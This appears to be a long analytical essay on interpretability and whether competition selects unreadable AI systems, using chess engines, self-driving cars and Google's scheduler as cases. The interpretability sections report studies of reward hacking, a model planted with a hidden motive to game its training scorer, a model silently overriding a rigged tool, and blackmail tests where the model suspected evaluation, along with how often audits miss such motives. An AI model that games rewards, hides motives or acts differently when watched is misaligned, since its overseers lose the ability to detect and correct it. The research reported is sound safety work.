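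The kind of training data seems to matter a great deal. In the same study, six language models ordered the items within a category very similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families from different developers. This is another reason to expect the concepts of a model trained on payment records to overlap less with human ones than those of a model trained on human writing.

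*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters resembled one another in how they represented a problem but not in how they worked towards an answer. The resemblance was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. This would make it less useful to inspectors, who mostly want to know how a model reached its decision. Untrained models were also more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612, so much of the similarity may come from a shared design. However, Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are inflated, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

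Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation and calls for analyses of what representations do in a task, which is close to Harding's use test. There is good evidence that models share broad categories, but much weaker evidence that they share the details.

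These studies also provide little evidence about the upper end of Olah's curve. The strongest language model in the original study by Huh and colleagues was Llama 3 70B, from 2024. Evidence that similarity levels off among recent models does not show that their concepts have become alien, because it comes from comparing them with vision models, not people.

### Human concepts in a superhuman chess program

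Chess programs surpassed humans long ago, so researchers can use them to test whether concepts move further from human ones beyond human ability, though only in one narrow activity. AlphaZero is especially useful because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human concept inside it must have come from chess itself.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that chess players already use. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to more complicated ones from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that uses formulas to score things like threats and the value of the pieces. For each concept, they trained a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, to predict the concept's value. They repeated this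 for every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

Probes detected many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Their accuracy was typically low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly as AlphaZero became a better player. This strongly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, since AlphaZero had no access to human play and still learned many of the concepts that human players had found.

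A few concepts followed Olah's curve. The match between AlphaZero's internal numbers and Stockfish's score for threats rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's score for the value of the pieces also became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. AlphaZero may have replaced these concepts with alien ones, or it may have developed better versions of them. Stockfish's formula for threats is a simplification that programmers wrote, and a grandmaster's sense of a threat might not match it well either. The probes show only that information is present, so they can't be used to decide between these two explanations.

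In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) conclude more boldly that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. They studied a small model, with 270 million parameters, that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They tested it for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Their best method detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would achieve 50%.

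The experiment compared layers within one model, not models of different strength, so it doesn't show that stronger models form concepts further from human ones. The last layers are used to select a move, which may no longer require a description of the position. The pattern also isn't universal in chess. McGrath and colleagues found that many concepts in AlphaZero remained about equally detectable from the middle of the network onwards.

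A second test by Lomasov and colleagues suggests that even a recognisable concept may only partly match the human one. They used Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. Accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%, although an outpost means the same thing in both games. Someone who had found the concept in ordinary positions would have overestimated how well it applied in Chess960.

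### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People had already learned from game-playing programs by studying their moves. Filan noted in his review that Go players had changed how they play in the corners, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside a program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

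To find the layers most likely to contain it, they first fed AlphaZero's network a total of 17,184 positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set of internal vectors occupied. The vectors from AlphaZero's games occupied more directions in two late layers, including one involved in choosing moves. In the raw input, AlphaZero's games occupied fewer directions than the human ones, so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the difference.

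To extract a concept, the researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen continuation with a clearly worse one and looked for a direction v along which the chosen one scored at least as high at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's vector at step t of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its vector at the same step of the worse continuation. Many directions satisfy this condition, so the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

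They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept counted as teachable if another AI agent that lacked it got better at playing positions like the examples it was shown. It counted as novel if it contained information found in the vectors from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games.

In one example, White has a promising attack that most players would continue by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to start regrouping on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the opposing king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

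The students were four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. They looked for the best moves in positions based on the concepts, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and then tried more positions. They were given examples of the concepts but no definitions in words. Afterwards they matched AlphaZero's moves more often, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. There were only four players, each compared with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement could have come from chance or from practice with this kind of puzzle.

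Whether these concepts were alien depends on how much the labels leave out. Schut and colleagues report that many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. A concept is new but not alien if a short combination of familiar ideas fully captures it. If players can learn it only from examples, it is alien in the sense that it had no human equivalent, but not in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter sense.

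The experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to learn. The teachability filter removed any concept that another AI agent couldn't learn from examples, and the method could find only concepts represented as directions. Some of the discarded directions may have been noise, but others may have been concepts that people can't learn.

There may be no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Olah was asked about AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program, and guessed that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort, and expected the effort to grow as models became more capable. Schut and colleagues chose exceptional chess players partly because they were more likely to grasp new concepts. They also suggest that in fields other than chess, people may need new language to communicate a machine's knowledge.

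That effort would add to the legibility cost. A bank might have to show its specialists hundreds of cases before they could recognise an unfamiliar pattern in its credit model, and what they learned would be of little use to a judge who hadn't had the same training.

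## Can a system that was not built to be read be read afterwards?

If interpretability tools could read any network accurately and cheaply after training, competition could favour end-to-end systems without making them unreadable. By late 2026, researchers could use such tools to read a surprising amount of a large language model, but they could not show that they had found everything important.

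### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, which McGrath and colleagues used to find human concepts in AlphaZero. To look for irregular income in a credit model, researchers would run the records of freelancers and salaried customers through the network and save each customer's vector h from one layer. They would then choose weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out close to 1 for the freelancers and close to 0 for the others. Finally, they would check the probe on customers whose records they had not used to fit it.

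A probe takes so little computation that developers can leave it running all the time. On nuFormer's vectors it would need about a thousand multiplications, while the network needs roughly 300 million for each token. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at the task) while it is happening. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

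However, each probe tests for only the concept its makers chose, and a probe that scores well has passed only Harding's information test. To train a probe for an alien concept, researchers would first need some other way to find examples of it.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find concepts that nobody has thought to look for, researchers need a way to divide the network's activity into parts. Neurons, the units inside a layer that each output one number, are the obvious choice, but early researchers found many that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so that different concepts share neurons.

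A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this overlap. It converts the vector h into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction d for each feature:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

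Suppose h is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h perfectly from the first two, with strengths of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 using the first two and 0.5 using the third, so training favours the third. Reducing its strength to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but lowers the total loss to 0.4975. Training would favour the third direction even if the network computed the other two separately, so the description with the fewest features may not match what the network computes.

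Researchers, or language models they use, then name each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. They can test a name by switching the feature off and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. These tests matter because the usual summary scores can be high even when the autoencoder is applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

The amount of output is itself a problem. According to the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about things like syntax that don't matter for safety. If 50 features are active at each token, a 1,000-token answer gives an analyst 50,000 activations to interpret.

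Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reduced this by averaging the vectors over a whole answer before training the autoencoder. For a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better full description 77% of the time. But it picked the right passage out of ten only 74% of the time using averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones.

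### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to recover how a model gets from one active feature to another, which a list of active features doesn't show. It usually relies on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a component's output from its input. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes replacing the main components of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with transcoders. Researchers can then run a prompt through the replacement model and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. In the simplest case, a feature's contribution to a later one is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Keeping only the largest contributions gives a diagram called an attribution graph.

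Anthropic used one of these graphs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the results of its software tools. In one test, the researchers asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph showed that the model had already worked out an answer while reading the question. A feature for numbers ending in 91 then outweighed the feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the calculator's result.

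A graph like this covers a single prompt, and researchers who replicated the method on several models in 2025 could explain only a minority of the prompts they tried. A complete account would have to hold for every input, as a program's source code does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this is hard even when the features are readable. Because features share limited space, the model's weights can imply strong connections between features that never interact in practice. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens.

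Most of these connections are probably harmless leftovers. But an inspector can't conclude that a connection is harmless just because it went unused, since it might matter for an input rarer than one in several million.

### The return to neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits directly through neurons. Nick Cammarata, who had helped to find the early evidence for superposition and now works at Goodfire, made the most optimistic claims that October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

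Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

On this account, much of the apparent muddle arises because neurons develop new uses from old ones during training. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These uses look unrelated to someone who sees only the trained network.

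Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah had found more interpretable than AlexNet. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were readable. The retrained version had newer design features but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those features to help deep layers learn better, and the gain in legibility was an accident. In terms of the Price equation, selecting for performance made networks more legible in this case.

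The essay is explicitly informal and presents its thesis as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. In a companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in most of the network raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mainly on the strong activations, at least on average.

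AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have undone.

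Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron adds the name "John" for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

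These findings make models easier to read, because neurons are already part of the model and nobody has to train a second network to find them. However, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the same techniques would work on the leading laboratories' models, because the laboratories don't publish their models' designs, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

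### Translating internal activity into text

All of these methods produce a collection of parts that someone still has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces sentences instead. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes a vector from one of the model's layers and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

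The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean vector).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A small part of a vector can determine an important decision, so these scores don't mean that the systems explained 60–80% of the model's behaviour.

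The reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's internal numbers. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention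 succeeded only about half the time.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a specific chronicle that was not in the text. Broad themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the input against the input itself, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not lower it.

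The method also takes a lot of computation. Training it for Google's Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, on top of the preparatory training. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer means generating half a million tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) called the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. The Jacobian lens, an alternative that needs less computation, reads out concepts with one fixed calculation per layer. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

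Translation suits language models better than it suits a bank's model like nuFormer, because the verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes and a copy of nuFormer cannot write English. A bank could try to train a separate language model as the verbalizer, but that model would have to learn what nuFormer's vectors mean from scratch. For now, the bank would mostly have to rely on probes, autoencoders and the study of individual neurons.

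### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Despite the optimism about neurons, Anthropic's interpretability team does not expect a complete account of its models. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components and working out how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

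According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's internal activity has proven difficult, but translating that activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is urgent partly because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift towards pragmatic interpretability by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case where simple steering of a model's internal numbers worked better than more complex methods.

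Lindsey's update is compatible with the findings about neurons. Someone could know what most neurons do and still not know how the model produced a particular answer, just as they could know what each employee of a bank does and not know how the bank came to refuse a particular loan. Cammarata could be right that the parts are understandable individually, even if they combine in too many ways for a full account to be practical.

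### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Partial reading is often enough for debugging, because the developer already knows that something is wrong and needs to find only one cause. A tool that is often wrong can still suggest where to look. In the rigged calculator case, the text descriptions first suggested that the model had worked out its answer in advance, and the attribution graph then supported this. A wrong suggestion would have wasted some of the researchers' time.

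Ruling out a harmful concept is much harder, because the developer has to know how often the tools would miss one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this in an artificial case. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward. The motive produced odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor with the text descriptions, but without the training data, identified the motive in 12–15% of its attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement.

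This is a large gain for someone who wants leads, but a failed search provides very little reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit finds nothing, the chance is still

(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%.

An audit that found 95% of hidden motives would reduce it to about 0.6%.

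Twenty audits that each had an independent 15% chance of catching the motive would together catch it 96% of the time, but audits can all fail for the same reason. In this experiment, descriptions from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. Auditors who always examined the later layer could miss the motive every time.

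The tools can even miss what a model writes. In a simulated test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The text descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's responses did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions for tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

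Researchers test their tools by planting something in a model and trying to find it again. They can plant only what they can describe, so the rate at which the tools miss alien concepts is unknown and may be impossible to measure this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be impossible to put into words. A verbalizer might then describe an alien concept as the nearest familiar one or leave it out, and researchers can't tell from the missing 20–40% of the variance which parts are noise. The same difficulty applies to Cammarata's unexplained 2–4%, which would amount to between 40,000 and 80,000 poles in a model with a million neurons.

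### Do reading tools improve as fast as models?

Tools for reading AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. The rise from 1.7% to about 90% overstates the progress, because the models, the tools and the criteria all changed, but even a much smaller rise would be impressive. Better models also improve the tools, because AI agents now write and test the descriptions of neurons. The tools can be ready before a model is released, as when Anthropic used text descriptions in its safety checks of Opus 4.6.

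But as models do more reasoning without writing it down, tools that read their internals have to reveal things that a person could previously have read on the page. Translation takes more compute as models get larger, because it requires training two copies. Progress also depends on models keeping roughly their present design, and testingthewaters suggests that the neuron findings might not carry over to a fully recurrent model, which would feed its internal results back into itself.

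On this evidence, tools for investigating known faults may well keep up with models, but tools for ruling out unknown concepts started far behind and show little sign of catching up. Competition could widen this gap. A company can see the benefit of a tool that explains why its product misbehaves, because it can check the explanation and fix the fault. It gains much less from a tool that shows a model has no unknown concepts, since much of the harm from such concepts might fall on other people. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave safety reasons for changing course, but both moved towards work whose results they can check soon.

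## What has competition selected where readable and unreadable systems both existed?

Chess programmers, self-driving companies and Google's data-centre engineers have all chosen between software that people could read and a neural network that did the same job. They made different choices, and their reasons help test the argument that competition selects for unreadable systems.

### How Stockfish lost its handwritten formulas

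Stockfish is a free chess program developed by volunteers. Like Deep Blue, it searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. Until 2020, experts wrote this function by hand, choosing which chess concepts it combined and adjusting the formulas through test games. A player who doubted Stockfish's score for a position could see how much each concept had contributed to it.

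In August 2020, the developers added a neural network for the same purpose. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes basic inputs instead of chess concepts and learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. The program updates only part of the network after a typical move, so the network runs efficiently on ordinary processors. But SamCopeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second with the network as with the formulas.

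The developers compared the two versions by having them play each other. Chess programmers express such results in Elo points, which depend on the average score per game, p, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)).

In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It averaged 0.630 points per game, a lead of 93 Elo points. In a second test of 40,000 games, with more time and more processor threads, it led by 89 Elo points. The margin of error was about two Elo points in both tests.

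For the next three years, Stockfish used both a neural network and its handwritten evaluation function. The developers kept the handwritten function unchanged through five releases, partly in case it could supply useful inputs to the network or the search. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that it never did. By 2023, the program used the handwritten function only when one side was so far ahead that a quick, rough score was good enough.

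The developers deleted the function that summer. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the program was about two Elo points weaker without it, a loss of two or three points in every thousand games. They accepted the loss because the old function made up roughly a quarter of the code and someone had to maintain it. Selection for playing strength alone would have kept the readable code. Maintenance is also part of the burden of legibility, and it led the developers to remove the formulas once the network had made them almost useless.

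Some users objected when Stockfish removed its handwritten evaluation. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, amchess (2023) complained that the community did not care about giving human players a tool to improve with. A post in *Bad idea of the community* argued that comparing the handwritten evaluation with the network's had helped people understand the network's moves. But the players who valued legibility did not maintain the code. Because anyone can copy and modify Stockfish, amchess could keep the handwritten function in a related program, ShashChess, though only for a handicap mode.

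### Self-driving companies meet in the middle

Early self-driving systems were chains of separate modules. One module detected cars and pedestrians, another predicted where they would go, and a third planned a path. Programmers decided what each module passed to the next, which might include a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Engineers could therefore trace a bad manoeuvre to a missed pedestrian or a wrong prediction.

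Tesla gave up this design for an end-to-end system. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, saying that the company had used modules "because it was so much easier to debug". Elluswamy explained the change in an October 2025 post, which Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces in translation. In one example, a car has to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly crossing into an empty oncoming lane. People find this easy to judge but hard to write down as a rule. In another, some chickens want to cross the road and some geese want to stay where they are. A module that reported only the type and position of each bird would leave out which ones want to cross.

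Elluswamy also cites Sutton's bitter lesson. His examples support the first premise of the selection argument, that having to use human concepts makes a system perform worse, and Tesla had experience with both designs. But Tesla picked the examples, and they don't measure how much the modules reduced performance.

Wayve, a British company that sells driving systems to carmakers, trains a single network for the whole driving task. Its customers include Nissan, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024, so investors are helping to select designs before most drivers have tried them. Understanding AI suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the comparison with leading AI laboratories.

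Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, moved in the same direction but not as far. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its engineers found that a large collection of specialised modules became unmaintainable as the service grew, and they replaced it with fewer, larger models. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

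Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three main networks. One combines signals from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. The third predicts what other road users will do and plans a path. Waymo trains all three together, end to end, but they remain separate networks. They exchange vectors that nobody designed, but they also output descriptions of the objects around the car, their attributes and the road layout that engineers can check. A separate layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This layer also uses AI, so the rules it enforces may be easier for engineers to read than its workings.

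Waymo considers the checking layer essential. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since strict standards would favour the company with the most driverless experience.

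Companies that prefer end-to-end systems have added parts that people can read. Elluswamy says an end-to-end network can be hard to debug, but that this is not a major problem in practice because the network can also produce intermediate outputs for engineers to inspect. One is a 3D reconstruction of the scene, which takes about 220 milliseconds. Tesla also has a model that reasons in ordinary language, and a small version was already running in its cars in 2025. Wayve's diagram of its design includes a safety subsystem, though Understanding AI could not find out how it works. Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models write out their reasoning along with the path they plan. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, still divides driving into defined components such as sensing and planning, each with its own model or models, according to its *Physical AI*.

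Waymo's addition shows more about how the car drives than Tesla's does. Tesla's reconstruction can show that the network has information about a pedestrian, but the car might still steer by other cues, so the reconstruction passes Harding's information test but not necessarily the use test. Waymo's car uses its list of objects in a check that can stop it from following a path, so at least some of its behaviour depends on concepts that engineers can read.

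### Whether the readable cars are safer

The best safety evidence concerns Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The crash rate varied by city, from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

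Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. Waymo (2026) reports 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Its Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its service launched (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four of them happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and the two with reported injuries happened during tests with a driver (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage.

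Tesla also sells driver-assistance software that a person must supervise. Motorhead (2026), a critical commentator, calculates in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes with the software in use rose faster than its mileage in 2026. The share of miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36% to 42%, which could explain part of the increase in the crash rate. Crashes under human supervision are weak evidence of how the network would perform alone.

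Even complete mileage data would not isolate the effect of readability. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras, so a difference in safety could come entirely from the sensors. The IIHS data also end in 2024, a year before Waymo described its current system. The evidence shows that a company can run a partly readable system safely on a large scale, but not whether a pure end-to-end network with the same sensors would have done better or worse.

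Carmakers' purchases provide a little more evidence. Mobileye tells investors that it wins contracts where reliability matters most, while some carmakers test other architectures on vehicles that carry less risk to their business. This fits the inequality for the bank's loan model, since a buyer with more to lose should value finding faults more, but it is Mobileye's own account of its sales. CTech's *Mobileye enters robotaxi race with independent service plan* reports that Mobileye's robotaxi partnerships are progressing more slowly than expected. The company now plans its own service, starting with about 100 vehicles in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Mobileye puts self-driving tech in 230 million cars*.

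### A readable rule for Google's data centres

Google chose readable code for a task that a neural network could also have done. A program called Borg assigns computing jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found a better rule for ranking the machines. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automated test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes.

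For each machine with room for a job, let c be the processor capacity the job needs divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. If a job would take half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine, the same job might take 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory, for a score of −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. Borg would prefer the first machine, because the second would be left with plenty of idle processors and little memory to go with them. An engineer can work this out on paper and predict how the rule will treat a job it has never ranked before.

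Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The announcement also lists advantages of readable code, including that engineers can debug it and predict its behaviour.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's scientific work, says that reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training used for AlphaZero) might schedule jobs better than readable code. But a neural network would then decide where each job ran, he says, and engineers would not know how to debug it if something broke. The published summary of the interview adds that engineers prefer readable code even when it performs slightly worse.

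The scheduling rule doesn't support that stronger statement. AlphaEvolve's developers gave both better performance and legibility as reasons for choosing it over deep reinforcement learning. Google therefore gave up no performance to get a rule its engineers could read, and the case can't show how much it would have given up.

AlphaEvolve also complicates Sutton's lesson, because it relies on large-scale search, one of the two methods he recommends, and still produced something people can read. It could do so because it searched among programs instead of adjusting the weights of a network. Kohli describes how the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg studied the code of a program from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, and found symmetries in a mathematical problem that nobody had recognised before. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero had no such code to read and had to infer its concepts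 from examples.

Larger programs may be harder to follow. Google Cloud, which sells AlphaEvolve, quotes the payments company Klarna on a project that doubled the speed of a machine-learning pipeline. AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs and found rewrites that Klarna said "no engineer would have tried". Readable code can also make unreadable models faster to train. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in Gemini by 23%, which reduced the model's training time by 1%.

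### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Performance gap | Cost of failure | Ease of testing | Who bears the loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's evaluation function | Network ahead by about 90 Elo in 2020 | A lost game | Very easy | Users, very slightly | Network replaced the formulas |
| Supervised driving at Tesla | No public measurement | Injury or death | Hard | Driver, company and other road users | End-to-end network with some readable outputs |
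| Driverless taxis at Waymo | No public measurement | Injury or death, and possible loss of the service | Hard | Company, passengers and other road users | Hybrid with readable checks |
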